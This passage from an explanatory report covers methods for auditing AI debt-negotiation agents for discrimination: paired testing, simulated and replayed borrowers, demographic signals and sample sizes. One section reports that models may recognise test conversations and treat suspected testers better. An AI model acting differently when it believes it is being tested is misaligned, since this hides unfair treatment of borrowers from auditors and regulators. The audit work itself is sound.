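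Some proposed shortcuts would give badly wrong results in a negotiation. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) treats a path as justifiable if at least one mediator on it is an "explaining" variable, meaning one that legitimately accounts for a difference. If a lender persuaded a court to treat counteroffers as explaining, it would also be excused for inviting them unevenly, since the invitations affect the price only through counteroffers. It would be better to judge each step on the path separately.

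Nilforoshan and colleagues have a more basic objection to building such definitions into decisions. They prove that when a policy is designed to satisfy one of them, there is almost always an unconstrained policy that everyone with preferences in a broad class would prefer. One prominent definition would require a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. The objection is weaker against an auditor who only measures the paths, but it would matter if a regulator ordered lenders to block all of them. For example, a lender that had to block the path through income could no longer offer larger discounts to poorer borrowers, who might mostly belong to group B.

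### Whether haggling is a legitimate difference

A lender has reasonable arguments for treating a borrower's bargaining as a legitimate difference. Sellers commonly give discounts to people who ask. Borrowers' bargaining habits do not come from the lender, and the Supreme Court has said that disparate impact law should not make defendants liable for disparities they did not create. The 2009 examination procedures also seem to allow for differences in how borrowers negotiate. An auditor who leaves bargaining out of the regression could blame the agent for habits that borrowers already had.

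Asking for a lower interest rate often saves money in ordinary consumer credit. In a LendingTree survey covered in Fox LA's *Most cardholders who asked for lower interest rates got them, survey finds*, the average reduction was 6.3 percentage points. On a $7,000 card debt, cutting the rate from 25% to 18.7% saves someone who pays $250 a month about $1,346 in interest.

The evidence that groups haggle differently is less clear, because final prices reflect what both the customer and the seller did. Chandra, Gulati and Sallee found in *Who Loses When Prices Are Negotiated* that demographic characteristics explained at least 20% of the variation in what people paid for identical new cars. Prices rose with the buyer's age, more steeply for women. In a press release from the Rotman School of Management, the researchers say there is no evidence that dealerships overcharge women specifically, and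 they point to better education and jobs among younger women. But prices would look the same whether dealers conceded less to older women or older women asked for less. Car loans raise the same difficulty. Chicago Booth reports research that found larger markups for women and minorities, but, as in the Ally case, the markups alone don't show how each customer bargained.

Experiments can separate how a person negotiates from how the other side responds. In *Bargaining while Black*, Hernandez, Avery and colleagues (2019) ran three studies of salary negotiations. More racially biased evaluators expected Black job seekers to negotiate less than white ones. When Black job seekers negotiated anyway, these evaluators gave them lower starting salaries, apparently because they became more reluctant to concede. The evaluators were people, not language models, but the result still weakens the lender's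 argument for controlling for haggling. Discrimination may itself lead people to haggle less, since those who expect a penalty for haggling have good reason to avoid it, and the reward for haggling may depend on the person's race.

An auditor can directly check whether a counteroffer earns each group the same reward by estimating its value separately for each group in the regression. In the running example, a counteroffer is worth 10 points to both groups. If it were worth 10 points to group A and 5 to group B, a regression that estimated a single value for everyone would hide the difference.

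Many borrowers also lack the knowledge they need to haggle. Yang and colleagues quote a debtor who tells the collector to go ahead and have him thrown in jail, and they classify this as a lack of legal awareness. Somebody who believes that jail is the alternative would find it hard to hold out for 58%, and it would be odd to call that borrower's silence a free choice.

The strongest argument against controlling for who named a figure concerns disparate impact specifically and comes from Ian Ayres, the expert witness in the Honda case. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) quotes his example from *Griggs*, where the employer required a high school diploma. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have shrunk the measured racial gap by hiding the effect of the rule the workers were challenging. If a plaintiff challenges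 a rule that gives discounts only to people who name a figure, controlling for who named one makes the same mistake, which Jung and colleagues call *included-variable bias*.

One proposed middle course is *risk-adjusted regression*. The auditor uses all the available information to estimate the one thing that legitimately matters, such as the chance that an applicant will default, and then compares groups while controlling only for that estimate. Finally, the auditor tests how much unrecorded factors could change the result. In an analysis of 2.2 million police stops in New York City, this method showed substantially larger racial gaps in searches for weapons than a standard regression had.

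For a debt settlement, the estimate might be the share of the balance the borrower can afford to pay. Suppose borrowers who make a counteroffer can afford 3 points less than others, but the agent gives them 10 points off. A counteroffer then justifies 3 points of discount. Group A counters 40 percentage points more often, so this explains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points of the 4-point gap and leaves 2.8 points, or $112 a borrower, unexplained. The result depends on what the lender may legitimately pursue. If the lender may seek the most that each borrower will agree to pay, a counteroffer predicts that amount very well, and the unexplained gap returns to zero.

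On balance, the case for leaving counteroffers out of the main comparison is better. The gap among equally late borrowers is $160 whichever explanation is right, and measuring it requires no assumption about the conversation. The case for including counteroffers is strongest in a disparate treatment claim about the agent's final concessions, but even there the auditor should report the invitation rates next to the adjusted figure.

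### When the borrower has an agent too

Some borrowers will soon use their own AI agents to negotiate, if they don't already. The quality of a borrower's agent would then be another mediator, and it would depend partly on what the borrower can afford.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents were given the retail price. The buyer's agent also got its own budget, and the seller's agent got an estimate of the wholesale cost. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they examined, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model.

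| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Change in price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | Baseline |
| Weaker (three models) | Strong | 3.0% to 5.1% | 1% to 2% higher |
| Strong | Weaker (three models) | 11.3% to 17.4% | 7% to 14% lower |

The difference was only 1% or 2%, but two of the three weaker buyers got about half the discount. Debt settlements have much more room for bargaining than retail prices, so the cost of a weak agent could be larger there.

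The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. A lender that settles a debt is in the seller's position because it gives up its claim for a price. If the pattern carries over to debt settlement, the lender's choice of agent would affect the terms more than the borrower's choice.

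Some of the weaker agents' failures would be especially harmful to people in debt. Several buyer agents revealed their budget early despite instructions not to, and some then accepted more than the retail price. Agents with large budgets also settled sooner, and the average discount fell by nearly 9 points between the tightest and the most generous budgets. A borrower's agent could harm the borrower in the same way by volunteering a bank balance. If it mentioned the borrower's age or Social Security income, it would disclose a prohibited basis to the lender that the borrower never meant to reveal.

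The models were all available by early 2025, the deals were simulated, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare demographic groups. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents spent a week trading the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. In two of the four parallel versions of the market, each person had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People rated the fairness of their deals almost identically with either model (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is even). A lender therefore can't rely on complaints to find out that one group's agents are doing badly.

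It is less clear whether the model or its owner's instructions matter more. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra found that the instructions mattered more. They had people write instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota, with a bonus for getting a better price. Everyone had the same goal, yet the writers' individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, while better models made little difference. The writers' gender helped predict results even though the agents had no information about it, and some patterns were the opposite of those between human bargainers. The two studies may conflict because Imas and colleagues' participants could test and rewrite their instructions as often as they liked, while Anthropic's gave theirs in an interview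 of under ten minutes.

Suppose borrowers in group B use weaker agents more often. The lender's agent might treat all agents alike and concede less to the weak ones because they bargain less hard. Or it might recognize a weak agent from its phrasing and open with a higher demand. If the auditor controls for the quality of the borrower's agent, both cases will look fair.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies, a baseline agent service for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability. It also points out that agents could reduce some existing inequalities. In the running example, the effect depends on which borrowers have agents that always name a counteroffer. If every borrower had one, and the lender's agent still took 10 points off, both groups would settle at 58% on recent debts and 48% on older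 ones, closing the 4-point gap. If only group A had such agents, the gap would widen to 6 points, and an auditor who controlled for counteroffers would still find no gap.

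## Testing an agent with matched borrowers

An auditor who has only past conversations must decide which parts of them to control for. A *matched test* avoids much of this problem because the auditor arranges the conversations. The agent is contacted by two borrowers with the same debt and the same story, who differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name or an accent. If the agent repeatedly offers one of them worse terms, the signal is the likely reason. Researchers used this method on people long before software, and their best-known test of bargaining took place in car showrooms.

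### The car dealership experiment

For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ayres (the law professor who testified in the Honda case) and Siegelman sent 38 testers to 153 randomly chosen dealerships around Chicago. Two testers visited each dealership, usually within a few days of each other, and bargained for the same model of car. One was always a white man, and the other was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. The researchers randomly assigned testers to dealerships and randomly chose who in each pair went first.

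The researchers chose testers who were 28 to 32 years old and had three or four years of college. The testers wore similar clothes, drove similar rental cars, and gave the same answers if a dealer asked about their job or address. They trained for two days but did not know that a second tester would visit or that the study concerned discrimination, so they had no reason to influence the result.

Each tester picked a car, said they could arrange their own financing, and waited for an offer, asking for one after five minutes. Five minutes after the dealer's first offer, the tester countered with the researchers' estimate of what the car had cost the dealer. From then on, the tester followed one of two rules:

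- **Split the difference:** name the midpoint between the dealer's latest offer and the tester's own.
- **Fixed concession:** raise the last offer by 20% of its distance from the sticker price, whatever the dealer did.

The visit ended when the dealer accepted an offer or refused to go on. Nobody bought a car.

| Testers | Visits | First offer above dealer's cost | Final offer above dealer's cost | Dealer's concession |
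|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | $455 |
| White women | 53 | $1,127 | $656 | $471 |
| Black women | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | $362 |
| Black men | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | $289 |

Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men, and their final offers to Black women were about $410 higher. The $92 gap for white women was not statistically significant. In 43.5% of the pairs, the dealer's first offer to the white man, before any bargaining, was lower than the final offer to his partner. The average negotiation lasted 45 minutes.

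The first offers best isolate the dealers' behavior, because the testers had barely spoken. The final offers are closer to what a customer would pay. When Ayres and Siegelman compared testers at the same dealership, the gap for Black women grew from $281 in first offers to $405 in final ones, while the gap for Black men stayed at $1,061. An auditor who checked only an AI agent's first offers could miss a gap that develops later.

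Ayres and Siegelman suspect that dealers were guessing how much each kind of customer would pay, although their data do not strongly support any single theory. Black testers did no better at minority-owned dealerships, but the researchers could identify only nine dealerships in the sample as Black-owned. An agent trained to collect money could learn to make the same kind of guess without any hostility.

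### Doubts about paired testing

James Heckman and Siegelman made the main methodological objection in 1992. Researchers cannot assign race at random, so they have to match testers on every trait that matters, and they may overlook one. The later car study had only five Black male testers. If those men shared some habit that dealers disliked, the results would look like racial discrimination. Ayres and Siegelman found little sign that individual testers affected the prices, but they could not check for differences correlated with race.

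Ayres (1995) reports that in an earlier test in Chicago, dealers asked Black women for more than three times the markup they asked of white men, and Black men for more than twice. Black testers fared worse in both tests, but the results differ on whether men or women fared worst. Each group had so few testers that this order could depend on who the researchers hired.

Testers also differ from ordinary customers, who rarely open by offering the dealer's own cost and who choose where to shop and how hard to push. Goldberg's 1996 study of household spending data found no significant difference between the average prices that white and minority buyers paid for new cars, though Ayres's smaller 2002 study of transactions found that Black buyers paid more. A showroom test can measure whether a dealer quotes a higher price to a Black customer who bargains exactly like a white one, while spending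 data measure the prices people pay, which also depend on how and where they bargain.

Testing by text message removes most of the matching problem because the messages can be identical. In *Race, Sexual Orientation, and Intersectionality in Distributive Negotiation Outcomes for Men*, Chang, Kirgios and Zlatev (2026) had fictitious buyers contact 3,000 sellers of used cars on Craigslist. The buyers were Black, East Asian or white men, and either gay or straight. Sellers were 7.7 percentage points less likely to answer gay white men than straight white men, and less polite to Black and East Asian men than to straight white men.

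In a second experiment with 500 people, Chang and colleagues found that rude replies made people less willing to negotiate in future. An auditor should therefore record an agent's manner as well as its prices, since a borrower may not try to bargain again after a rude reply. Software could rate the manner. Yang and colleagues had a language model score 200 debt collection dialogues for how well the collector treated the debtor, and nearly 73% of its scores fell within one standard deviation of the human scores. An auditor would still need to check that the model's ratings are equally accurate for each group.

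### Testers in lending

Bank regulators have used the same idea sparingly. Rata Associates' *Comparative File Review vs Matched-Pair Testing* (2026), a page by a fair lending software company, notes that the phrase "matched-pair" appears once in the OCC's handbook. The handbook tells examiners to consult specialists about sending testers who pose as potential applicants. The 2009 interagency procedures do not contain the phrase. Many vendors use the phrase for software that compares existing loan files, so a lender that buys "matched-pair testing" may get a tool that never contacts the lender's AI agent.

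The CFPB sent testers to branches of BancorpSouth, a regional bank, to ask about mortgages, and used the results in a discrimination case that it and the Justice Department settled in 2016. Advocacy groups also run tests. In 2020 the National Community Reinvestment Coalition asked matched Black and white testers to call banks about emergency small-business loans, and it reported differences in how the banks treated them.

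Debt collection is harder for outsiders to test than lending, because anyone can ask a bank about a mortgage but a tester cannot negotiate a late debt without owing one. The lender can create fictitious test accounts, and an examiner could ask it to. An advocacy group would have to recruit people who are really behind on payments, and no two of them would have the same debt, income and history.

### Three designs for an AI agent

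A lender or examiner with access to the agent can test it in three main ways.

| Design | What stays the same | What the agent can vary | What a gap proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers on a fixed script | The account, the borrower's facts and the rules for answering | Its questions, tone and offers, and when it stops | The agent responds to the testers' names or voices, if they are otherwise alike | Differences in how real borrowers talk and bargain |
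| Simulated borrowers played by a language model | The account, the borrower's private facts and the simulator's settings | Everything, and the simulated borrower reacts | The agent and the simulator together produce different terms | Whatever the simulator gets wrong about real people |
| Replay of a real transcript with one signal changed | Everything both sides said up to a chosen point | Its next reply | The signal changes the agent's reply at that point | Effects that build up over the rest of the call |

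#### Human testers on a fixed script

For the lender in the running example, a scripted test would go as follows.

1. The lender creates pairs of accounts with the same $4,000 balance, the same lateness and the same payment history.
2. The auditor writes one set of answers about work, income and hardship, and a rule for making counteroffers.
3. Chance decides which account in each pair gets which name or voice, and which tester calls first.
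4. The testers call, and the auditor records every offer, every invitation to name a figure and every refusal.
5. The auditor averages the difference within pairs.

The counteroffer rule affects whether matched testers behave alike. Suppose testers start at $1,600 and follow a fixed-concession rule, moving a fifth of the remaining distance to $3,200 each time. Their next two offers are $1,920 and $2,176, whatever the agent does. If they instead split the difference between their own last offer and the agent's demand, their offers depend on the agent. A tester who hears an opening demand of $3,200 next offers $2,400, while one who hears $2,800 offers $2,200. The agent's unequal opening demands have made one tester bargain less hard. Real borrowers might respond the same way, but the auditor can no longer say that both testers behaved alike.

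Using human testers brings back the problem of unmatched people. Software can keep the wording and timing identical by reading the script in two synthetic voices or typing it under two names. *The Same Email, Signed Differently* (Heierli and de Spindler, 2026) builds on this idea to test how language models handle emails that negotiate job offers. A chat is harder to script than an email because an adaptive agent may ask something the auditor did not foresee, and testers who improvise no longer match.

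#### Simulated borrowers

In this design, a language model plays the borrower, as one does for the debtors in DebtBench. The auditor gives the simulator private facts, such as income, savings and the most the borrower could pay, and lets it talk freely with the agent. The auditor then repeats the negotiation many times with a different group signal. A gap in outcomes between groups could come from the agent responding to the signal or from the simulator playing a member of group B as a less demanding bargainer.

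The auditor can separate these causes by varying the name the agent sees and the way the simulator talks independently. In this invented result, each cell is an average settlement percentage.

| | Agent sees a group A name | Agent sees a group B name |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator talks like group A | 60% | 61% |
| Simulator talks like group B | 63% | 64% |

The name costs the borrower 1 point ($40), and the way of talking costs 3 points ($120). A test that changed both at once would show a 4-point difference without separating the two effects. The 1-point effect is good evidence about the agent, but the 3-point effect is evidence about real borrowers only if the simulator reproduces group B's speech accurately. The auditor also has to remove the name from the agent's messages before passing them to the simulator, which might otherwise change its behavior in response to the name.

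*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, uses a compromise between a script and a free simulation. A program first fixes the other side's move and price, and a language model then puts them into words. The model is told to repeat the exact price and add nothing new, and its politeness, verbosity and aggressiveness can be adjusted. An auditor could use the same technique to send an agent a $1,920 counteroffer in a blunt version and a hesitant one, changing the borrower's manner of speaking but not their bargaining position.

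#### Replaying a real call

In a replay, the auditor takes a real call and stops it just before one of the agent's offers. The auditor then changes one signal, such as the borrower's name, and has the agent write its next reply many times for each version. The comparison uses a real borrower's words and does not require test accounts.

In the closest published precedent, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), 18 language models graded human call agents from 3,000 transcripts of real customer service calls. The researchers changed details that should not affect the grade, such as the call agent's name, pronouns or past scores. Another model checked that each altered transcript kept its meaning, and the researchers discarded and retried those that failed. The *flip rate*, the share of comparisons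 in which a yes-or-no judgment changed, ranged from 5.4% to 13.0% across the models. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

An auditor who uses this method for debt negotiations should look at the flip rate and also compare the groups' average offers. The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so a high rate does not show that one group gets worse offers. The agent's replies also vary by chance, so the auditor should replay the unchanged call to measure that variation.

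Replays cannot easily continue past the agent's new reply. If the agent asks about medical bills, the recording contains no answer, and the borrower's next recorded remark may make no sense. The auditor can stop there and repeat the test at other points in the call, or let a simulator finish the conversation. A replay also keeps everything the agent did earlier in the call, including any failure to ask a question. Replays work less well for testing accents, because software that changes the accent in a recording may also change other features of the voice.

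#### Choosing the signal

The results of all three designs depend on which signal the auditor changes. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They indicated the user's race through a first name, African American English, earlier chats or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, Black users appeared to fare better with at least one signal and worse with another. An auditor who used only one signal would have reached a different conclusion from the one most signals supported about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

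The models sometimes seemed to treat a group differently without recognizing it. OLMo2, for example, never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other models' did. Names are also imperfect signals. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked models what names suggested and found that names convey social status and familiarity as well as race. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic signals and reporting each result separately. For a debt agent, the obvious choices are the signals it already receives, such as the name on the account and the language of the call.

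### What a script leaves out

A fixed script isolates the agent's response by making all borrowers behave alike, but in the running example, differences in borrowers' behavior could explain the whole gap between equally late borrowers. Borrowers who name a figure get 10 points off, and group B's borrowers do so half as often as group A's. Either they haggle less or the agent less often invites them to name a figure (40% of the time, against 90% for group A). The table shows the gap each test would find on the more recent debts, assuming the testers carry whatever signal the agent reacts to.

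| Who calls the agent | If group B haggles less | If the agent invites group B less |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who always name a figure | 0 points | 0 points |
| Testers who name a figure only when invited | 0 points | 5 points |
| Real borrowers | 4 points | 4 points |

When testers wait for an invitation, those in group A settle at an average of 0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 68 = 59%, and those in group B at 0.4 × 58 + 0.6 × 68 = 64%. When testers always name a figure, both groups settle at 58%, and the agent appears fair unless the auditor also counts its invitations. Neither script can detect a gap caused by how real borrowers in group B haggle, because testers in both groups haggle the same way.

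This blind spot is serious when the agent negotiates well. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that the strongest sellers opened very high and then conceded just enough to close, so the price each buyer paid depended on how hard they resisted. One such seller kept 88.4% of the possible gains from trade against Gemini 2.5 Flash. If every tester follows the same script, they all resist equally, and the auditor never sees these price differences.

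A free simulation can include differences in haggling, but only those the auditor builds in or the simulator produces on its own. If 40% of simulated group B borrowers name a figure, as in reality, the simulation will reproduce the 4-point gap. If the simulator exaggerates a stereotype and only 20% do, group B will average 66% and the gap will be 6 points. The auditor needs recordings of real borrowers to set these rates. Wang and colleagues point out that private information, which strongly shapes how debtors bargain, is difficult to model.

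For most audits, the scripted test should come first because its result is easier to interpret. Simulations are better for finding conversations to examine closely than for estimating how much real borrowers lose.

### Experiments on models that bargain

Researchers have tried simple versions of these tests on language models. *What's in a Name?* (2024) asked models how much to offer someone selling a car or a bicycle. The models suggested much higher first offers when the seller's name was common among white people. When the question included a reference price, the offers became almost identical. A lender's limits might have a similar effect, although a range of 40% to 80% leaves much more room for differences than a single price.

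In a study published in the journal *Mathematics*, Khaki and Choi had GPT-4 Turbo negotiate as both buyer and seller, playing men and women from four racial groups. A player that knew the other side's race and gender made more profit than one that did not. According to *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of the study by the vendor OwnYourAI, sellers earned $1.03 more from Latino buyers than from white ones, in a game where the average profit without such information was $5.85. Buyers instructed to plead and act desperate did considerably better.

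The $1.03 is more relevant than the extra profit from knowing who is on the other side. A player could use that information against every group equally, so the extra profit does not by itself prove unequal treatment. But these results are mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023. The instructions also stated race openly, which a lender has no reason to do.

A newer test uses the same car buyer as Ayres and Siegelman, including the job at a bank and the prosperous Chicago neighborhood. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, to recommend a first offer to this customer. They used 125 names from six groups and collected 25,000 responses.

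When Jev had only the customer's name, the groups' average prices were within $11 of one another. When it also had the customer's race and gender, they were within about $20. The only statistically significant racial difference was $12.30, in favor of Black customers. Chicago's dealers had made opening offers $935 higher to Black men. But Jev set one price and never had to decide when to concede.

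*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test by Vohra and Ravikiran in which names also made no reliable difference. They changed only the names on hiring, lending and medical applications. None of their 36 preplanned comparisons was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

These experiments suggest that names alone have small effects in some newer models when the task is a single judgment. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that makes concessions over many turns, and none of them involves debt collection. There appears to be no published test in which a debt-collecting agent negotiates with borrowers who differ only in race or sex.

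### What a changed name proves in law

Suppose the lender in the running example runs many matched pairs, and the agent settles 3 points higher ($120) when the account has a name common in group B. The debt, story and counteroffers were the same and names were assigned at random, so the name caused the difference. A name is not a legitimate indicator of how much someone can pay, so the lender has no obvious business reason for the extra $120. This is evidence of disparate treatment, which ECOA still forbids under the CFPB's 2026 rule.

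The lender could argue that the agent reacted to the social class the names suggested, since class is not a prohibited basis. The auditor can answer much of this objection by using several names from each group that suggest different classes. The lender could also argue that it never intended the result, but that argument becomes much weaker if the lender has seen the test and keeps using the agent unchanged.

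A gap linked to accent or dialect is harder to classify. An accent is not itself a prohibited basis, so the plaintiff would have to show that it serves as an intentional proxy for national origin or race. A disparate impact claim would not require that proof, but only some laws still allow such claims.

A disparate impact claim also requires facts about real people. The effect on a group depends on how many of its members have the feature as well as on how the agent responds to it:

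gap between groups = effect of the feature × (share of group B with it − share of group A with it)

In the earlier example of an accent that makes a borrower's result 4 points worse, 60% of group B and 10% of group A have the accent, so the gap between the groups is 4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 2 points. If equal shares of both groups had the accent, there would be no gap. Only data on real borrowers can supply those shares. An agent could also pass every name test and still cause the 4-point gap in the running example by rewarding borrowers who name a figure.

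Regulation B's confidentiality for self-tests probably covers negotiations with fictitious borrowers, because they produce information that is not in the lender's records. It is less certain to cover replays, because they start from recorded calls. If a test finds a likely violation, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep the protection.

### When an agent treats testers differently

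A matched test has limited value if the agent can tell that the caller is a tester. Ayres and Siegelman report that dealers never seemed to suspect the testers in their study. Language models may be better at spotting them. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, although not as well as people could. A debt agent might notice that an account has no history, or that several borrowers in a row have told it the same story.

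An agent's familiarity with a famous test may also make the results misleading. Jev solved a well-known probability puzzle in all 500 attempts, but failed all 500 when Imperatrice and colleagues rewrote it. They do not claim that Jev had memorized the original. But their car buyer also comes from a famous experiment, so Jev's nearly equal prices may not carry over to a less familiar customer.

The possibility that an agent recognizes testers weakens findings of no discrimination more than findings of discrimination. An agent that behaves unusually well with suspected testers will look fairer than it is, so a gap that still appears is probably real. If the agent offers worse terms to callers with certain names because it is more suspicious of them, it is still treating them differently because of their names.

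Auditors can also make tests harder to recognize by varying the stories, giving test accounts a plausible history and calling through the same system as customers. Tonneau and colleagues warn that a model reached through a developer's interface may behave differently from the product people use, because companies add their own instructions and filters. Replays of real calls should be especially hard to spot.

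Auditors can also compare testers with real borrowers. If real borrowers who are equally late and name the same figure settle at 58% on average, and testers settle at 52%, the agent is probably treating testers differently or the script omits something that matters. If the lender had set up the agent to be gentler with test accounts, that would be strong evidence that the lender knew about the problem.

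## How many conversations an audit needs, and how long its result holds

A language model's replies vary by chance, so the same agent can give the same borrower different offers on two tries. A matched test with one call under each name therefore cannot show whether the names caused a difference in the offers. The auditor has to measure the chance variation first, then hold enough conversations to distinguish a real gap from it.

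### Measuring the noise

To measure the noise, the auditor sends the agent the same account, story and name several times and records how widely the settlements vary. Research on other kinds of AI agents suggests the variation can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models repeatedly on the same 500 programming problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In one setup, a model solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. Its *temperature*, the setting that controls random word choice, was zero, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still made its answers vary. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to try different solutions.

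Those figures are totals over 500 problems, and scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim and 0.10 on the same claim two runs later. Scores varied most on complex tasks, because each extra decision gives runs another chance to diverge. A negotiation over many turns also gives them many chances to diverge.

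A simulated borrower also adds noise. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of agents that run an online shop, a supplier played entirely by a language model changes its prices from run to run, and a persuasive agent can talk it below its minimum price. The benchmark therefore uses a program to set the supplier's prices, as *TERMS-Bench* does, so that more of the remaining variation comes from the agent.

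### Working out the sample size

In the running example, equally late borrowers in the same group have settlements with a standard deviation of 10 points. The usual formula for the number of independent conversations needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when the agent is fair. The 0.84 corresponds to a *power* of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gap of the stated size if it exists. For a gap of 4 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 6.25, or about 98 conversations per group. Halving the gap to 2 points quadruples the number to about 392.

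Even with 98 conversations per group, one audit in five would miss a real 4-point gap. With 40 per group, more than half would miss it, so a small audit that finds no gap is weak evidence that the agent is fair.

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, which they are not if the auditor reuses borrower profiles. Suppose the auditor writes separate profiles for each group and runs each one ten times. Conversations from one profile resemble each other, because the borrower has the same job and the same medical bills every time. If differences between profiles account for 30% of the variance in settlements, the *within-profile correlation* is 0.3, and the number of conversations has to grow by a factor of:

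1 + (conversations per profile − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The number of conversations needed per group rises from 98 to about 363, or roughly 37 profiles run ten times each. An auditor who ran only ten profiles ten times each would have 100 transcripts per group but only as much information as 27 independent conversations.

A matched test largely avoids this problem because the borrower's circumstances cancel out of the comparison, leaving only the noise between runs. That noise is the other 70% of the variance, so about 69 conversations per group are enough if the name has a similar effect on every profile.

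| Design | To detect 4 points ($160) | To detect 2 points ($80) |
|---|---|---|
| A new profile for every conversation | 98 per group | 392 per group |
| Different profiles for each group, ten conversations each | 363 per group | 1,452 per group |
| Same profiles under both names | 69 per group | 275 per group |

An auditor should estimate the correlation from a pilot with the actual agent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 for AI agents run up to 64 times on each of a set of research questions, but those agents did not negotiate. At 0.77, the 363 in the table would be about 780.

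They also show that, with 400 runs and differences between questions five times as large as the noise, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. Adding profiles therefore usually improves precision more than adding repeats. But an auditor still needs at least two runs of some profiles to measure the noise. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a study of software that bargains over shipping rates, repeated each language-model negotiation ten times for this reason.

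### Why six groups always seem to differ

Comparing more than two groups can lead to another mistake, which *AgentFairBench* illustrates and corrects. The benchmark, from June 2026, has models make decisions about invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile appears in six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. For loans, the model approves or denies the application and assigns an interest rate tier from 1 to 5. Tests of three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produced 7,909 decisions.

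An early draft reported substantial bias, but the finding was almost entirely an artifact of how it measured disparity. The draft took the difference between the highest and lowest of the six scores and found that it was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of an identical profile. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. If the noise follows a bell curve, the average range of six runs is 2.534 standard deviations and the average difference between two is 1.128, so the ratio is about 2.25 even when the names have no effect.

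The same mistake would be easy to make with a debt agent. In the running example, settlements from identical calls vary with a standard deviation of about 8.4 points (the square root of 70). On average, two identical calls would settle 9 points apart, and the highest and lowest of six would be 21 points apart, or about $850. An auditor who tried six names once each would see one borrower pay hundreds of dollars more than another, even if the agent ignored names.

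The corrected method compares the range over six names with the range over six runs that use the same name. The uncorrected method put 32 of 40 comparisons above the noise, and the corrected one left 10. Most of those 10 came from Llama, whose runs with the same name were often so alike that there was little noise to compare with.

The developers also ran a test that can detect small differences that always favor the same groups. Within each profile, they shuffled the group labels among the six scores and recalculated the gap between the best and worst group averages, 10,000 times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the labels matter. After adjusting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference in 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions. All four involved hiring, and names suggesting white men scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points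 out of 100. An effect this small is hard to see in any single decision, and most name studies have found the opposite pattern.

No lending result was significant. One Llama result had a range 2.4 times the noise, but no group consistently did worse. The lending test was also weak, because it used only 12 profiles and the main model approved 94% of the borderline applications, which left little room for names to change the decision. With three runs of each version, the test had a 92% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 noise standard deviations but only a 48% chance for an effect of 0.5. In the running example, an effect of 0.5 would be about 4 points, so a test of this size would miss it about half the time. The developers recommend 36 profiles with three runs of each version.

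Every decision in the benchmark comes from a single call to the model. Even the condition that imitates a panel discussion has one model write both sides in a single reply, and requests for more information go unanswered. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether small differences grow over a conversation, as they did between first and final offers in Ayres and Siegelman's study of car dealerships.

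### Getting by with fewer conversations

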